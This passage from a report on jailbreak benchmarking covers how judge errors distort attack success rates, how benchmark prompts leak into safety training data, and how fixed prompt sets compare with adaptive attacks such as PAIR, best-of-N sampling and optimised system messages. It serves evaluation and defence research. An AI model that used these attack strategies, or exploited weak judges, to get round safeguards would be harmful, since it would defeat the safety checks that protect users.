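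Some of the increase over a single attempt could come from judge errors, which build up over repeated attempts. One researcher read the responses and estimated the true success rate at about 42%. The check was informal, but it supports the StrongREJECT-style judge over the keyword rule and suggests that most of the rise from 0% to 50% was real.

The study has no independent human labels for its main comparison, so it can show that judges disagree but not how often each one is wrong. The original StrongREJECT tests used a different judge model, so the accuracy they found may not hold for Qwen3 30B. The same Qwen3 model also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search. The persuasion attack ranked first under that judge, which might suggest that the judge scores attacks it helped produce more highly, but PAIR ranked only sixth. All three target models are small and two date from 2023,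 so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The team also ran the full experiment only once.

### Why judge errors change rankings

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If both rates were the same for every attack, and TPR were higher than FPR, the measured rates would still rank the attacks correctly, but the gap between any two attacks would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR.

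If a judge's error rates differ between attacks, they can reverse the attacks' ranking. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 30% of requests and attack B on 20%, and the judge catches 90% of the real successes of both. A's failures are plain refusals, and the judge counts only 5% of them as successes. B's failures are long stories that mention the crime without explaining it, and the judge counts 25% of them as successes. A's measured ASR is then 30.5% and B's is 38%.

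The same judge's error rate can vary widely between target models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* put the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate at 1% for GPT-4o, 6% for Llama 3 8B and 43% for a model with circuit breakers. (These are probably shares of the responses flagged as successes. The attack makes thousands of attempts per request, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of all safe responses would eventually count almost every request as a success.) Circuit breakers often turn a harmful answer into meaningless text, which may confuse the classifier. These false positives make the defence look weaker than it is.

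This is the same classifier that showed almost no bias in the StrongREJECT tests. When Chao and colleagues checked it against human labels for JailbreakBench, it agreed on 78.3% of responses, compared with over 90% for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. A judge's accuracy can be quite different from one set of responses to another.

Agreement rates can also flatter a judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak conversations, compared the safety classifier Llama Guard with people. They agreed on 77.2% of responses from DeepSeek 7B and 92.6% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

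κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.827 for Llama but only 0.145 for DeepSeek. Given the observed agreement, the DeepSeek value implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement on that model's responses. Two other judges' ASRs for DeepSeek differed by about 30%.

An attack can also exploit a judge unintentionally. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had counted all of these responses as successful attacks, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The labellers counted even incorrect instructions as harmful if the response was an attempt to comply, so a stricter human standard doesn't explain the difference.

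The study then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. These cases were unusually hard because the sample excluded responses that the first judge had dismissed, including most plain refusals. The judges would do better on the full set of responses from a normal test.

Judge errors can also change how attacks rank. To correct for false positives, the study multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. The attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so false positives build up. The correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed, and it ignores that when a request has several flagged responses, at least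 one may be really harmful.

Adding more judges is not a complete solution. On some requests the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

### The MLCommons judge

Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels for 859 responses to jailbreak prompts. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

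*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's test of catastrophic misuse, reports nearly the opposite balance of errors. On 600 labelled examples, its combination of three judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The formula gives the attack success rate each judge would produce if these error rates held everywhere.

| True rate | Leaderboard's judge | MLCommons judge |
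|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 42.5% |
| 40% | 31.9% | 56.2% |

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, because there are many safe responses to mislabel, while missed successes matter more when the true rate is high. The judge's error rate also varies by subject, which an average doesn't show. The leaderboard's judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in hacking, so if both subjects had the same measured ASR, the true rate would be higher in biology.

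The first row of the table reveals a problem with the MLCommons figures. With the published error rates, the measured rate would be:

0.836α + 0.379(1 − α) = 0.379 + 0.457α

If the judge made errors at the same rate in the full run as in the labelled sample, the reported unsafe rate would be at least 37.9%, even if no response were unsafe. The benchmark reports an unsafe rate of 18.65% under attack, so the judge's error rate must have differed between the two. Maple and colleagues do not make this check, which is calculated here from their published figures.

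If the judge flagged unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones in the full run, it wrongly flagged at most 18.65% of the safe ones, less than half the published rate. If it still caught 83.6% of unsafe responses, a true unsafe rate of 10% would imply a false alarm rate of 11.4%, and a true unsafe rate of 20% would imply 2.4%. At that catch rate, the true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 22%.

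The most likely explanation is that the labelled responses were harder to judge. Suppose the judge never flags a flat refusal but wrongly flags half of the other safe responses, such as vague stories and partial answers. A false alarm rate of 37.9% would then mean that about 76% of the safe responses in the labelled sample were not flat refusals. If that share were 20% in the full run, the false alarm rate would be 10%. The labelled responses came from 12 models and the results from eight, five of them large, so the share of flat refusals could easily differ.

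The labelled set also differs from the results in the attacks it covers. It includes ten attacks but lacks two that the team added later. The team also dropped one attack from the results after finding that the judge could not handle it. If that attack supplied a tenth of the safe responses in the labelled set and the judge flagged all of them, removing it would lower the false alarm rate to 31%, which is still far too high to explain the results.

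Chance could explain part of the difference between 37.9% and 18.65%, because the 859 responses came from only 15 seed requests. If responses to the same seed had a correlation of 0.3, the illustrative value used earlier, the 859 responses would give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on the 37.9% would then be about 14 points, which is less than the 19-point difference.

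Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Nine reviewers agreed well on an initial 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final label, but only one person labelled each of the rest. If unsafe responses were mislabelled as safe, the judge would seem to raise more false alarms than it did.

Whatever the cause, the error rates from the labelled sample can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. The Resilience Gap is also uncertain, because responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. Suppose 5% of responses were truly unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge caught 83.6% of them. If the judge's false alarm rate rose from 7.3% without the attack to 15.2% with it, that would produce the whole 7.57-point gap without any change in safety. Disguised unsafe answers that the judge missed would instead shrink the measured gap.

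Maple and colleagues argue that grading models relative to a reference model offsets some of the error they share. Each model's grade depends on its unsafe rate divided by the reference model's, and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor". But false alarms add to both measured rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If the true rates were 20% and 5%, the ratio would be 4. With a judge that caught 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 24.8% and 13.7%, a ratio of 1.8, and the model's grade would improve to "Fair".

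Human labels on a random sample of each model's responses to each attack in the full run would show how large these errors are. For the next release, the team plans a new judge and a larger set of human labels, with a process for settling disagreements between labelers.

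## What does a fixed set miss once models train on it or attackers adapt?

The attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of prompts can fall from one generation of models to the next even if the judge and settings stay the same. The newer models may be more robust in general, or the prompts, or close copies of them, may have entered developers' safety training data. The newer models may also have learned to recognise the forms of attack in the set, such as its role-play templates, while remaining just as vulnerable to other forms.

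Suppose an old version of the detective-novel chatbot gives away the ending on 40% of a file's attack prompts and a new version on 10%. A tester can look for the reason by writing two more sets of prompts, one that puts new requests into the old templates and one that uses templates nobody has published. If the old version would score 40% on all three sets, each explanation predicts different results for the new version:

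| Why the ASR fell | Old prompts | New requests, old templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the prompts | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| The model recognises the templates | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| The model is harder to fool in general | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Real models probably fall between these rows. The chatbot in the second row is still safer, because it stops anyone who copies a published template, but it gives no protection against people who write their own.

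A model that has learned to associate a template with harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that use it, which could help explain the negative gaps in the MLCommons results. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside capability scores, because a system can be safe simply by doing nothing.

### Benchmark prompts in training data

Most developers of commercial models don't publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark prompts. The research institute Ai2 did publish the data for Tülu 3, its training recipe for open models (*Tulu 3*, 2024). Chang and colleagues trained their 150 small models with this recipe and, before testing them, searched the training data for copies of their 6,532 test prompts.

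They used Tülu 3's own test for overlap, which looks for 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive tokens. The test marks each token of a benchmark prompt that lies in an 8-gram shared with a given training message. The prompt counts as overlapping if this share is above one half:

overlap = (tokens in shared 8-grams) / (all tokens in the prompt)

This test and an exact-match check for prompts too short to contain an 8-gram together removed 194 prompts. Chang and colleagues then removed 46 more that used the same templates as the overlapping prompts. This precaution is sensible because a model trained on a template with one request may well recognise it with another. The precaution eliminated 18 of the 114 templates.

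All but 16 of the removed prompts were human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. By the team's counts, the removals took out about 15% of HarmBench's roughly 1,500 such prompts. This could have happened without anyone deliberately training on HarmBench. Tülu 3's safety data includes jailbreaks that people had shared online, and HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks presumably came from some of the same places.

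The search found copies, but the team removed them before testing, so it didn't measure how much they would have lowered the ASR. The search can also mistake different prompts for copies. "Tell me in one short sentence who the murderer is" shares its first eight words with "Tell me in one short sentence who the author is". If each word is one token, the overlap is 80%, and the search counts the forbidden question as a copy of the harmless one. Chang and colleagues found some false matches like this among short prompts. The search can also miss paraphrases. Ai2's team tried comparing prompts by meaning as well, but had trouble telling paraphrases from requests that were only similar.

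The Ai2 team had already removed some overlap, taking out 5.4% of a collection of real conversations with GPT-4 and about 1% of each of two safety datasets. But they counted a training set as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in one of their own evaluations. Smaller overlaps could therefore remain, as could overlaps with benchmarks they did not use. This may be why Chang and colleagues still found copies.

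*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports similar problems with a guardrail, a model that screens prompts for attacks. The developers first looked for copies by comparing runs of four characters, but this removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training texts, so they switched to runs of three words. After training, they still found overlap with 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections, whose source repository they had used for training, and with 3.2% of ToxicChat, a set of user messages. They warn that their check cannot find translated or disguised copies.

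Some developers deliberately train on benchmark requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) turned HarmBench requests into jailbreaks and kept the cases where a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This produced 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. The paper measured ASR on two other sets, so training on HarmBench doesn't bias its own results. But anyone who later ran HarmBench on those models would be testing them partly on requests they were trained on.

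### Scores on public and new prompts

If familiarity with public prompts lowers the ASR, models should do worse on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the accuracy of several guardrails on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

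These drops are far too large to be chance, but they don't prove contamination. The published prompts are openly harmful, while the harm in the new ones is clear only from context. A guardrail trained on neither set might do just as badly on the harder new prompts. The study also tested guardrails, which only label text, rather than the chat models whose refusals a jailbreak benchmark measures.

A fairer comparison would include an older model, trained before the public set came out, to show how much harder the new prompts are. The effect of familiarity is then:

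familiarity = (fall in ASR on public prompts) − (fall in ASR on new prompts)

Suppose the older model has an ASR of 40% on the public prompts and 50% on the new ones, and a newer model has 10% on the public prompts and 45% on the new ones. The ASR falls by 30 points on the public prompts but only 5 on the new ones, so familiarity accounts for 25 points of the apparent progress. This assumes that a real gain in safety would lower both rates by the same number of points, which is less plausible when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

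### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same models

A fixed set of prompts misses attackers who change their approach after a failed attempt, even if no model has trained on those prompts. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (December 2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues showed how large a difference this can make. They studied a single forbidden behaviour, giving detailed help with making a bomb, because they expected a narrow problem to be easier to solve than jailbreaks in general.

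One defence was to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attack prompts from HarmBench. Attack prompts made up 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data for the three trained versions. PAIR is an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another. An automated classifier flagged 338 of the original model's responses to PAIR as harmful, but only one from the three trained versions combined, and that was a false alarm.

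A developer who stopped there might have thought the problem was solved. The table shows the ASRs under PAIR and three other tests. Human judges counted an attack as successful only if the response gave detailed, usable help. The fixed set contains 321 published jailbreaks.

| Model | Fixed set | PAIR | Hand-written attack | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.06% | 100% | 0% |
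| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained, 11% attack prompts | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Trained, 15% attack prompts | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| Trained, 16% attack prompts | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

All three trained versions had a 0% attack success rate on the fixed set, but each failed at least one other test. Wang and colleagues were not surprised that training worked against PAIR, because its prompts resemble those in the training data. The fixed set was an even easier test, since some of its jailbreaks also came from HarmBench. GPT-4o, which the team had not trained this way, would also have looked perfectly safe if tested only on the fixed set.

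The columns measure different things, so a higher number doesn't always mean a stronger attack. PAIR's rate is a share of all its attempts, including the early failures, which helps explain why it did worse than the fixed set against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hand-written attack's rates come from only ten responses per model, so the differences between the trained versions are rough estimates. Random search scored 0% against the last version, but it did produce one borderline response, and the team think further tuning could have produced a clear success.

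*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests on more recent models in March 2026. It used 150 harmful requests, half from JailbreakBench and half from HarmfulQA. In the fixed test, every model received the requests with the same short system message. In the adaptive tests, one of three programs repeatedly rewrote that message to get more harmful responses. All three programs were designed to improve models' performance on ordinary tasks.

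GPT-5.1 judged each response and gave it a danger score from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores.

| Test | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed system message | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| Optimised with MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| Optimised with GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| Optimised with SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

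Every model scored worse under all three programs, and the ranking changed. Qwen was the second safest of the four in the fixed test and the least safe under two of the three programs. Its score rose by 0.70 under SIMBA, compared with 0.13 for Gemini, which had less room to rise. Claude was the safest in every test, although its score rose more than sevenfold under SIMBA.

These are averages of a danger score, so a rise from 0.09 to 0.79 doesn't mean that the ASR rose from 9% to 79%. The programs also optimised for the same judge that later measured their success, and may have exploited its mistakes. The team read 25 responses and agreed with the judge's scores, but that is a small sample for 16 combinations of model and test. The team doesn't explain whether the final scores came from requests the programs hadn't already used. If the same 150 requests were reused, the results partly reflect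 how well the programs fitted those requests.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can write the system message. Developers building on a model can normally do this, but ordinary chatbot users can't. Part of the difference between the tests may therefore come from giving the attacker more control, though the fixed test also had a system message that encouraged the model to answer.

### What fixed sets do well

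Adaptive tests have their own problems when used to compare models. Zhang and colleagues point out that these tests give each model different prompts under inconsistent computing budgets. Suppose each query has a 2% chance of breaking model A and a 1% chance of breaking model B. If a tester makes 50 queries per request to A and 200 to B, the ASRs will be about 64% and 87%, and B will look less safe although it is harder to break. With 100 queries each, the ASRs are about 87% and 63%, and the ranking is correct.

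To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues recommend matched response budgets, in which every attack collects the same number of responses. This removes the most obvious inequality, but some attacks still need extra computation between responses, and a tester who knows one model well may choose a better starting point for that model. Shamsi and colleagues ran their three programs at different preset levels of effort, so SIMBA's lead is weak evidence that it is the best attack of the three.

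The identical prompts, low cost and repeatability of a fixed prompt set matter most for checking whether a known failure has returned. Software engineers similarly keep a test for every bug they fix and rerun it after each change. A developer who has trained a model to refuse 500 particular jailbreaks can send it the same 500 after every update. Overlap with the training data does no harm here, because the test checks whether the training still works.

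A high ASR on an old public benchmark is more informative than a low one. A model that fails on prompts its developer could have downloaded years ago is vulnerable even to unskilled attackers, whereas a low ASR could come from real robustness or from training on the benchmark.

A fixed set can also reveal failures that adaptive attacks miss. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation and blocks dangerous ones. It withstood all four kinds of adaptive or specially written attack they tested, but one jailbreak from the fixed set of 321 published ones consistently got past it. Without that set, they might have reported that nothing had broken their defence.

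### Private prompts, new versions and regeneration

Benchmark builders can slow a test set's ageing by keeping it private. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a system called BenchRisk to rate how well 26 language-model benchmarks guard against causes of misleading results, including ageing. BenchRisk gives each possible failure a severity and a likelihood between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the risk. A benchmark earns points for every precaution that reduces the risk.

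For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can easily tune a model to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, restricts access, which BenchRisk treats as lowering the likelihood to 0.3. AILuminate therefore earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points.

On a "longevity" scale from 0 to 100, AILuminate scored 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scored 52, and the public version scored 9. No other benchmark scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less. Two of the safety benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team and AIR-Bench, scored 5 and 4. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT were not among the 26. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the builders' aims, since academic researchers have good reasons to publish their data.

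These scores are expert judgements about precautions, not measurements of how long benchmarks stay useful. The team also measured how quickly models caught up with humans on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but its puzzles may have been harder for models, and the team considers seven benchmarks far too few to draw conclusions. Some team members also helped build AILuminate, which ranked first.

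MLCommons applies much the same approach to its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, templates and code to stop developers from overfitting to them and to avoid spreading working attacks. The protection is incomplete because the plain requests come from AILuminate's public prompts. If a developer trained a model to refuse those requests only in their plain form, its baseline rate would fall while its rate under attack might hardly change. Its Resilience Gap would grow, making the model look less resilient.

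Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. StrongREJECT found 24 bomb requests in AdvBench because anyone could download it, and Chang and colleagues could search for overlap because both the benchmarks and Tülu 3's data were public. With a private set, outsiders can't look for duplicates or unanswerable requests, or relabel the responses to check the judge. The judge may have to stay private too. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer who had AILuminate's judge could use it to filter a model's responses and get a perfect score.

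MLCommons keeps its evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This allows some independent checking, but its value depends on who gets access and whether they can publish criticism. BenchRisk is not a substitute for such an audit. Its team plan to let builders score their own benchmarks and won't require evidence that they follow the practices they claim.

Outsiders can't check private prompts for flaws, but a builder can reduce this problem by randomly dividing one pool of prompts into a public half and a private half. AILuminate already has a public practice set and a private official one. Outsiders can inspect the public half for flaws that probably affect both, and a growing difference between a model's scores on the two halves would suggest familiarity with the public prompts. The private half still becomes less useful over time, though more slowly, for example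 because testing a commercial model through its provider's servers shows the prompts to the provider.

The alternative is to replace the prompts regularly. MLCommons publishes numbered versions of its benchmark and plans a version 1.1. New versions can include newer attacks, but their results can't be compared with earlier ones unless testers run some unchanged models on both versions. If a saved model has an ASR of 20% on the old version and 35% on the new one, the 15-point rise comes from the change in the benchmark.

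Jailbreak Distillation makes it easier to replace a fixed set of prompts, because Zhang and colleagues can rerun the process with little human work. This helps if models have learned the old prompts word for word. It helps much less if they have learned to recognise the attacks that produced those prompts, since the same attacks will produce similar prompts again, just as PAIR's new prompts resembled the ones that Wang and colleagues had trained their models to refuse. The builders can also add new attacks and development models with each release, but a regenerated set can't measure how a model would fare against attacks that no one has invented yet.
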